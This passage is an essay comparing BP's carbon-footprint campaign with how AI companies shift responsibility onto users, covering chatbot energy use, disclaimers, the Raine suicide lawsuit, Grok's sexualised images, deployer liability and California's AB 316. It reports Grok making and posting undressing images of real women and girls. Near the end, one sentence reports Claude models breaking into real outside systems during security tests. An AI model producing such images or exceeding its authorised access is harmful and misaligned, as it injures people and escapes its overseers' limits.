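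Innes's own figures don't support the scenario of two billion people each sending a hundred prompts a day. He gives ChatGPT roughly 900 million weekly users, which works out at about three prompts each a day. The scenario would require about 17.5 terawatt-hours a year, which is a lot of electricity but only 3.6 per cent of what data centres used in 2025.

In *For the climate, little things don't add up*, Masley answers this kind of objection by arguing that a tiny share of one person's emissions remains a tiny share when everyone is counted. This is right as long as both shares measure the same activity. But he also accepts that AI's share of global emissions is about ten times its share of a chatbot user's footprint, partly because people use other AI applications all day without realising it. They can't reduce the emissions from those applications by sending a chatbot fewer prompts.

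Doug Belshaw, who worked on a Friends of the Earth report about AI, calls Masley's argument whataboutism and wants governments to regulate big tech companies. Masley presumably wouldn't object to cleaner data centres, so the two disagree less than they appear to. Masley is right about what a person gains by giving up chatbots, but as Innes and Belshaw argue, this doesn't excuse the companies.

Most of those asking users to hold back are not AI companies. University of Southampton's *Impacts of GenAI on the environment*, a lesson on using AI, teaches that individual use increases companies' need for power-hungry data centres. It also sets an exercise using a footprint calculator, a type of tool that BP's campaign also promoted.

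### What happens when users see their energy use

*GPTFOOTPRINT* (Graves, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension for ChatGPT that was similar to BP's calculator. It converted each person's queries into equivalent cups of water and hours of lighting a bulb, and showed a score out of 100 over a picture that became bleaker as the score fell. A pop-up suggested a break after every seven queries.

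Nine students tried the extension for a week. They said they had learned a lot (4.11 out of 5 on average), and several felt guilty. Yet their queries rose from 113 in the week before to 134, an increase of 18.6 per cent. One student with writing to finish went from 1 query to 16, and without that student the rise was about 5 per cent. With so few people and no control group, the trial can't show whether the extension changed anyone's use. The trial also used an estimate of 2.9 watt-hours a query, twelve times Google's figure, so the students may have felt guilty about much more electricity than they used.

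Graves and colleagues worried that their tool "could seem to blame individuals over large corporations", but they went ahead because they thought public awareness could pressure companies. One of the students had already said that companies, not users, should take responsibility.

An energy label had a much clearer effect in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026). Klesel and Messer asked 365 people in the UK to choose between two fictional AI models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Some participants also saw an energy grade for each model, F for the five-star model and B for the three-star model. The share who chose the three-star model was 4.7 per cent without the grades and 39.3 per cent with them.

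Klesel and Messer had participants choose between two models, one labeled "efficient", without telling them that both were GPT-4o mini. People who picked the "efficient" model were still less satisfied and rated its answers lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, which is plausible, but because participants chose their own model, the two groups may already have differed in how they judged answers. The task was also short and unimportant, so a label might matter less when someone needs legal or medical help.

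Klesel and Messer recognise that a label leaves the user to choose between performance and the environment. They suggest that designers could make the efficient model the default, or automatically send each query to the smallest model that can handle it. Either change would be structural. They also suspect that telling people their impact is negligible could make a label less effective, in which case figures like Altman's would have that effect. Neither study measured support for regulation, so they can't show whether AI labels would reduce it the way a green-electricity nudge reduced support for a carbon tax.

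### How AI's energy use compares on the four features

Altman and Google made a believable claim about users' contribution, at least for text, but they said it was small. The second feature is mostly missing. BP advertised its message heavily, whereas Altman mentioned his figure in passing in an essay and Google published its own in a technical paper.

The third feature fits somewhat better. A company that publishes how much energy a typical prompt uses, but not the total for all prompts, draws attention to the number that makes it look best. But data centres still get a lot of scrutiny. Roling describes growing local resistance to new ones in the United States, and according to Ruf, Ireland's grid operator has halted new data centres in Dublin until 2028.

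None of the writers who make the comparison connects a per-prompt energy figure to a rule that governments delayed or weakened. Some rules came fairly early. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to document energy use in some cases, although users still have no standard label.

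## Does the comparison hold for harm done through AI products?

A chatbot or image generator can also hurt someone directly, for instance by giving false medical advice or producing a sexual picture of a real person. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) makes the fullest case that AI companies push responsibility for such harm onto users. It starts with climate change, where critics attacked the activist Greta Thunberg for using plastic bottles even though one person's habits hardly affect the climate. It argues that public debate has limited room, so arguments about how individuals use AI crowd out arguments about what companies and governments should do. The carbon tax experiments suggest that such crowding out can happen but is usually small.

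Maitra and colleagues never mention BP. Few writers seem to have applied the BP comparison to this kind of harm, and those who mention BP, like Stamps, mostly write about electricity use.

Some of their evidence is weak. They write that Altman called politeness to AI a waste of money, when he called it money "well spent". The warnings that companies attach to chatbots are stronger evidence.

### Warnings that the output may be wrong

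OpenAI tells ChatGPT users, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Maitra and colleagues argue that this shifts the work of checking answers onto users, while the chatbot's confident tone discourages them from doing it. They make the same complaint about the companion apps Character.ai, which reminds users that the AI is not a real person, and Replika, which warns them that it "is not equipped to give advice".

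Berengueres and Sandell (2023), in *Applying Standards to Advance Upstream & Downstream Ethics in Large Language Models*, had already called such a disclaimer from Google "blame shifting". They quote a user who compared the disclaimer to The New York Times announcing on its front page that its content may be wrong and that it isn't responsible.

Still, the warnings are true, and users would be worse off without them. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father suing OpenAI over the suicide of his 15-year-old son, says the boy would not have touched ChatGPT if he had known of a risk (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The objection is to companies that warn users about a problem when they could have fixed it. Similarly, under American product liability law, a manufacturer that could reasonably have designed out a danger generally can't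 escape liability just by warning about it.

A warning to users also doesn't protect anyone else. Google's AI summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he is suing in Ontario. He could not have protected himself by checking important info. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) cites tests that found mistakes in about 10 per cent of Google's summaries, and calculates that this amounts to 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The calculation assumes every search produces a summary, so the true number is probably lower, but it would still be large.

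In a German case over another false summary, Google argued that it was only presenting other people's content. The court held Google responsible, partly because the AI summary contained information that appeared in none of the sources (Prindle Institute, 2026).

### Terms of use in court

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI. In its court response that November, the company said that, if anything could be called a cause, his death resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025) reports that OpenAI also cited its terms of use, which prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm and told them not to rely on output "as a sole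 source of truth or factual information".

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming Raine for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

OpenAI also made an argument that doesn't require Raine to have done anything wrong. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If a court accepts this, it may find that ChatGPT did not cause his death. The misuse argument looks weaker, because misuse generally excuses a manufacturer in California only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a company that bans requests for self-harm advice has plainly foreseen that people will make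 them.

The filing is also poor evidence of a public relations strategy. Defendants who leave a defence out of their answer may lose the right to use it later, so lawyers tend to list every defence available. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day for the general public, doesn't contain the word "misuse". In it, OpenAI expressed sympathy and said its response to the court included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". BP paid to put its message in front of as many people as possible, whereas it was mainly journalists who publicised OpenAI's filing.

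In early 2026 a San Francisco judge joined Raine's case with about a dozen others so they could be handled together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) puts the total at thirteen, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts it at twelve. By December the group had grown to 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. Reports up to 1 December mention no trial or ruling on whether OpenAI is responsible for Raine's death.

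Much in the families' lawsuits depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win by proving that a defect caused the harm, even if OpenAI was careful. OpenAI argues that it is a service, in which case the families would have to prove carelessness. The European Union has largely settled this question with a revised directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, that counts software as a product.

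### Grok's sexualised images

Elon Musk's companies X and xAI blamed users much more openly. From late December 2025, people on X asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and girls in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. By early January, such requests averaged nearly 6,700 an hour, according to Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families.

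On 3 January, X's safety account announced that people who used Grok to create illegal material would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) points out that X neither apologised nor promised to change Grok. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) adds that new terms of service, effective 15 January, made users responsible for AI content they created. Musk wrote on 14 January that Grok generates images "only according to user requests", in a post that ForkLog reproduces.

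Musk was right that a user had to ask Grok for these pictures. But someone who uploads an illegal picture already has it, whereas Grok made these pictures and published them. Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* also records that in July 2025 xAI released a "spicy" mode that removed protections around adult content, a decision made by the company, not its users.

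X blamed its users for the images, but regulators were not persuaded. France called the images "clearly illegal" on 2 January, and the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. The European Commission and California's attorney general were also investigating, and some countries blocked Grok. By 15 January, less than two weeks after blaming its users, X had restricted Grok. It said Grok would no longer generate images of real people in a state of undress where this is illegal, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026).

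### Moving duties to deployers

Developers can also move responsibility to deployers, meaning the businesses, public bodies and professionals that use someone else's AI system. For high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, the EU's AI Act requires the developer to manage risks and document the system, and the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it.

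Large developers lobbied over where to draw this line. In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 "is not a high-risk system" by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses, according to a June 2023 Time report. Google and Microsoft had similarly argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk purpose, not on those that build general-purpose models. The final law doesn't treat a general-purpose model as high-risk in itself, but it gives developers of such models separate duties, including documentation and, for the most powerful models, safety testing.

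US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill would protect AI developers from many civil lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, makes a mistake while using their AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works and its limits, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. The professional would remain liable to the client. The bill goes further than a disclaimer because it would change who pays damages.

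Users of AI products could become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Many accounts blamed the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude but suddenly had to after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected.

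A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez bore some responsibility, since investigators concluded that she had been watching a video on her phone. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person staying alert for hours in a car that mostly drove itself.

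### The case for holding users and deployers responsible

Some users do intend harm. A woman is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The gunman is responsible for the shooting, whatever the court decides about OpenAI.

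Professionals also have duties they can't hand to a machine. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. Clients pay lawyers partly to check that the decisions they cite are real. Maitra and colleagues agree that courts were right to penalise lawyers for this and say they don't want to excuse individual misuse.

Deployers often know things that a developer can't. A bank knows that it is using a model to assess loans and who its applicants are, while the developer may see only text. A developer that were responsible for every possible use might block a nurse's question about overdoses along with a dangerous one, or not offer the product at all. Schneier on Security, which generally favours holding companies liable, accepts that liability could make many current uses of AI agents commercially unviable.

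Some people go further and blame the user entirely, because they see AI as a mere tool. The Algorithmic Bridge attributes this view to the writer Mike Solana, who seems to see ChatGPT as no different from a text editor. That view is hard to accept because ChatGPT, unlike a text editor, writes the defamatory sentence itself.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a way through such disputes in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Responsibility should go to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do it. For each precaution, add what it costs to the harm that still happens:

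total cost = cost of precaution + remaining harm

Suppose a chatbot would cause $5 million of harm a year if nobody did anything. The developer could build a filter for $1 million that prevents 80 per cent of the harm. Users could instead check every answer, which would take $5 million worth of their time and prevent 50 per cent.

| Precaution | Cost | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
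| None | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Developer's filter | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Checking by users | $5 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |

The developer should build the filter. Having users check answers would halve the harm but cost more than doing nothing, because millions of people would spend time checking answers that were mostly fine. But the filter's cost should include the useful answers it blocks, and if these push it above $4 million, the filter isn't worth building either.

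Now suppose that a hospital uses the model to draft medication instructions, again with $5 million of expected harm. The developer can't see patients' records, so its filter has to block a lot of harmless text. The filter costs $6 million and prevents only 30 per cent of the harm, so the total cost, including the remaining harm, is $9.5 million. The hospital can have a pharmacist compare each draft with the patient's record, which costs $500,000 and prevents 90 per cent of the harm. That brings the total to $1 million, so the hospital is the right party to hold responsible.

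That result depends on the pharmacist having time to check properly. If the workload is so heavy that the check prevents only 10 per cent of the harm, the total rises to $5 million, the same as doing nothing. The hospital would then be paying the pharmacist mainly to take the blame for errors they had no time to catch, as in Elish's crumple zone.

For Grok, the test points fairly clearly to xAI. X announced restrictions within days of the investigations opening, while the police would have had to pursue users one at a time. The Raine case is harder because nobody has shown how much harm OpenAI's safeguards prevent, although the company could evidently build them, since it announced parental controls and alerts for parents after the family sued. The test also covers only who should prevent the harm, not who is guilty of it. Someone who asks for a sexual image of a child has done wrong even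 if a filter would have been the easiest way to stop the image from being made.

### Blaming the machine

A company can also blame the AI itself. Air Canada came close to doing this after its chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about fares. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, called this "a remarkable submission", and ordered Air Canada to pay.

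California has since ruled out such a defence with AB 316, which became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in court "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0.

AB 316 is good evidence that lawmakers can act before a bad defence becomes established, but it is narrow. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence of "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". That includes users, so OpenAI can keep arguing that Raine misused ChatGPT.

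Developers don't always blame someone else. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It attributed this partly to the models' own reckless behaviour, although the tests involved no customer it could have blamed.

### How harm from AI products compares on the four features

The companies' claims about users are mostly true, as BP's was. Chatbots do make mistakes, and people did ask Grok for those images. But the AI cases include nothing like BP's advertising. ChatGPT's warning is a short line of text, and OpenAI made its misuse argument in a court filing. Musk's posts reached a huge audience, but no one has shown that they were part of a planned campaign.

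The companies haven't escaped scrutiny either. X's statement seems to have made critics angrier. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026, and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints around the same time.

The evidence on whether rules have become weaker is mixed. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, and the RISE Act, a bill in the US Congress, would limit lawsuits against AI developers. But California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Industry lobbying is a more obvious explanation for weak rules than anything companies have told users.

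In court, an argument that the user misused the product can reduce a company's legal liability, whereas an advertisement can only change what people think. If a California jury finds a user 30 per cent at fault, the compensation falls by 30 per cent, so a successful misuse argument would cost a family money whether or not the public believed it. But the families' lawyers can also demand OpenAI's internal documents, which historians have never had for BP's campaign.
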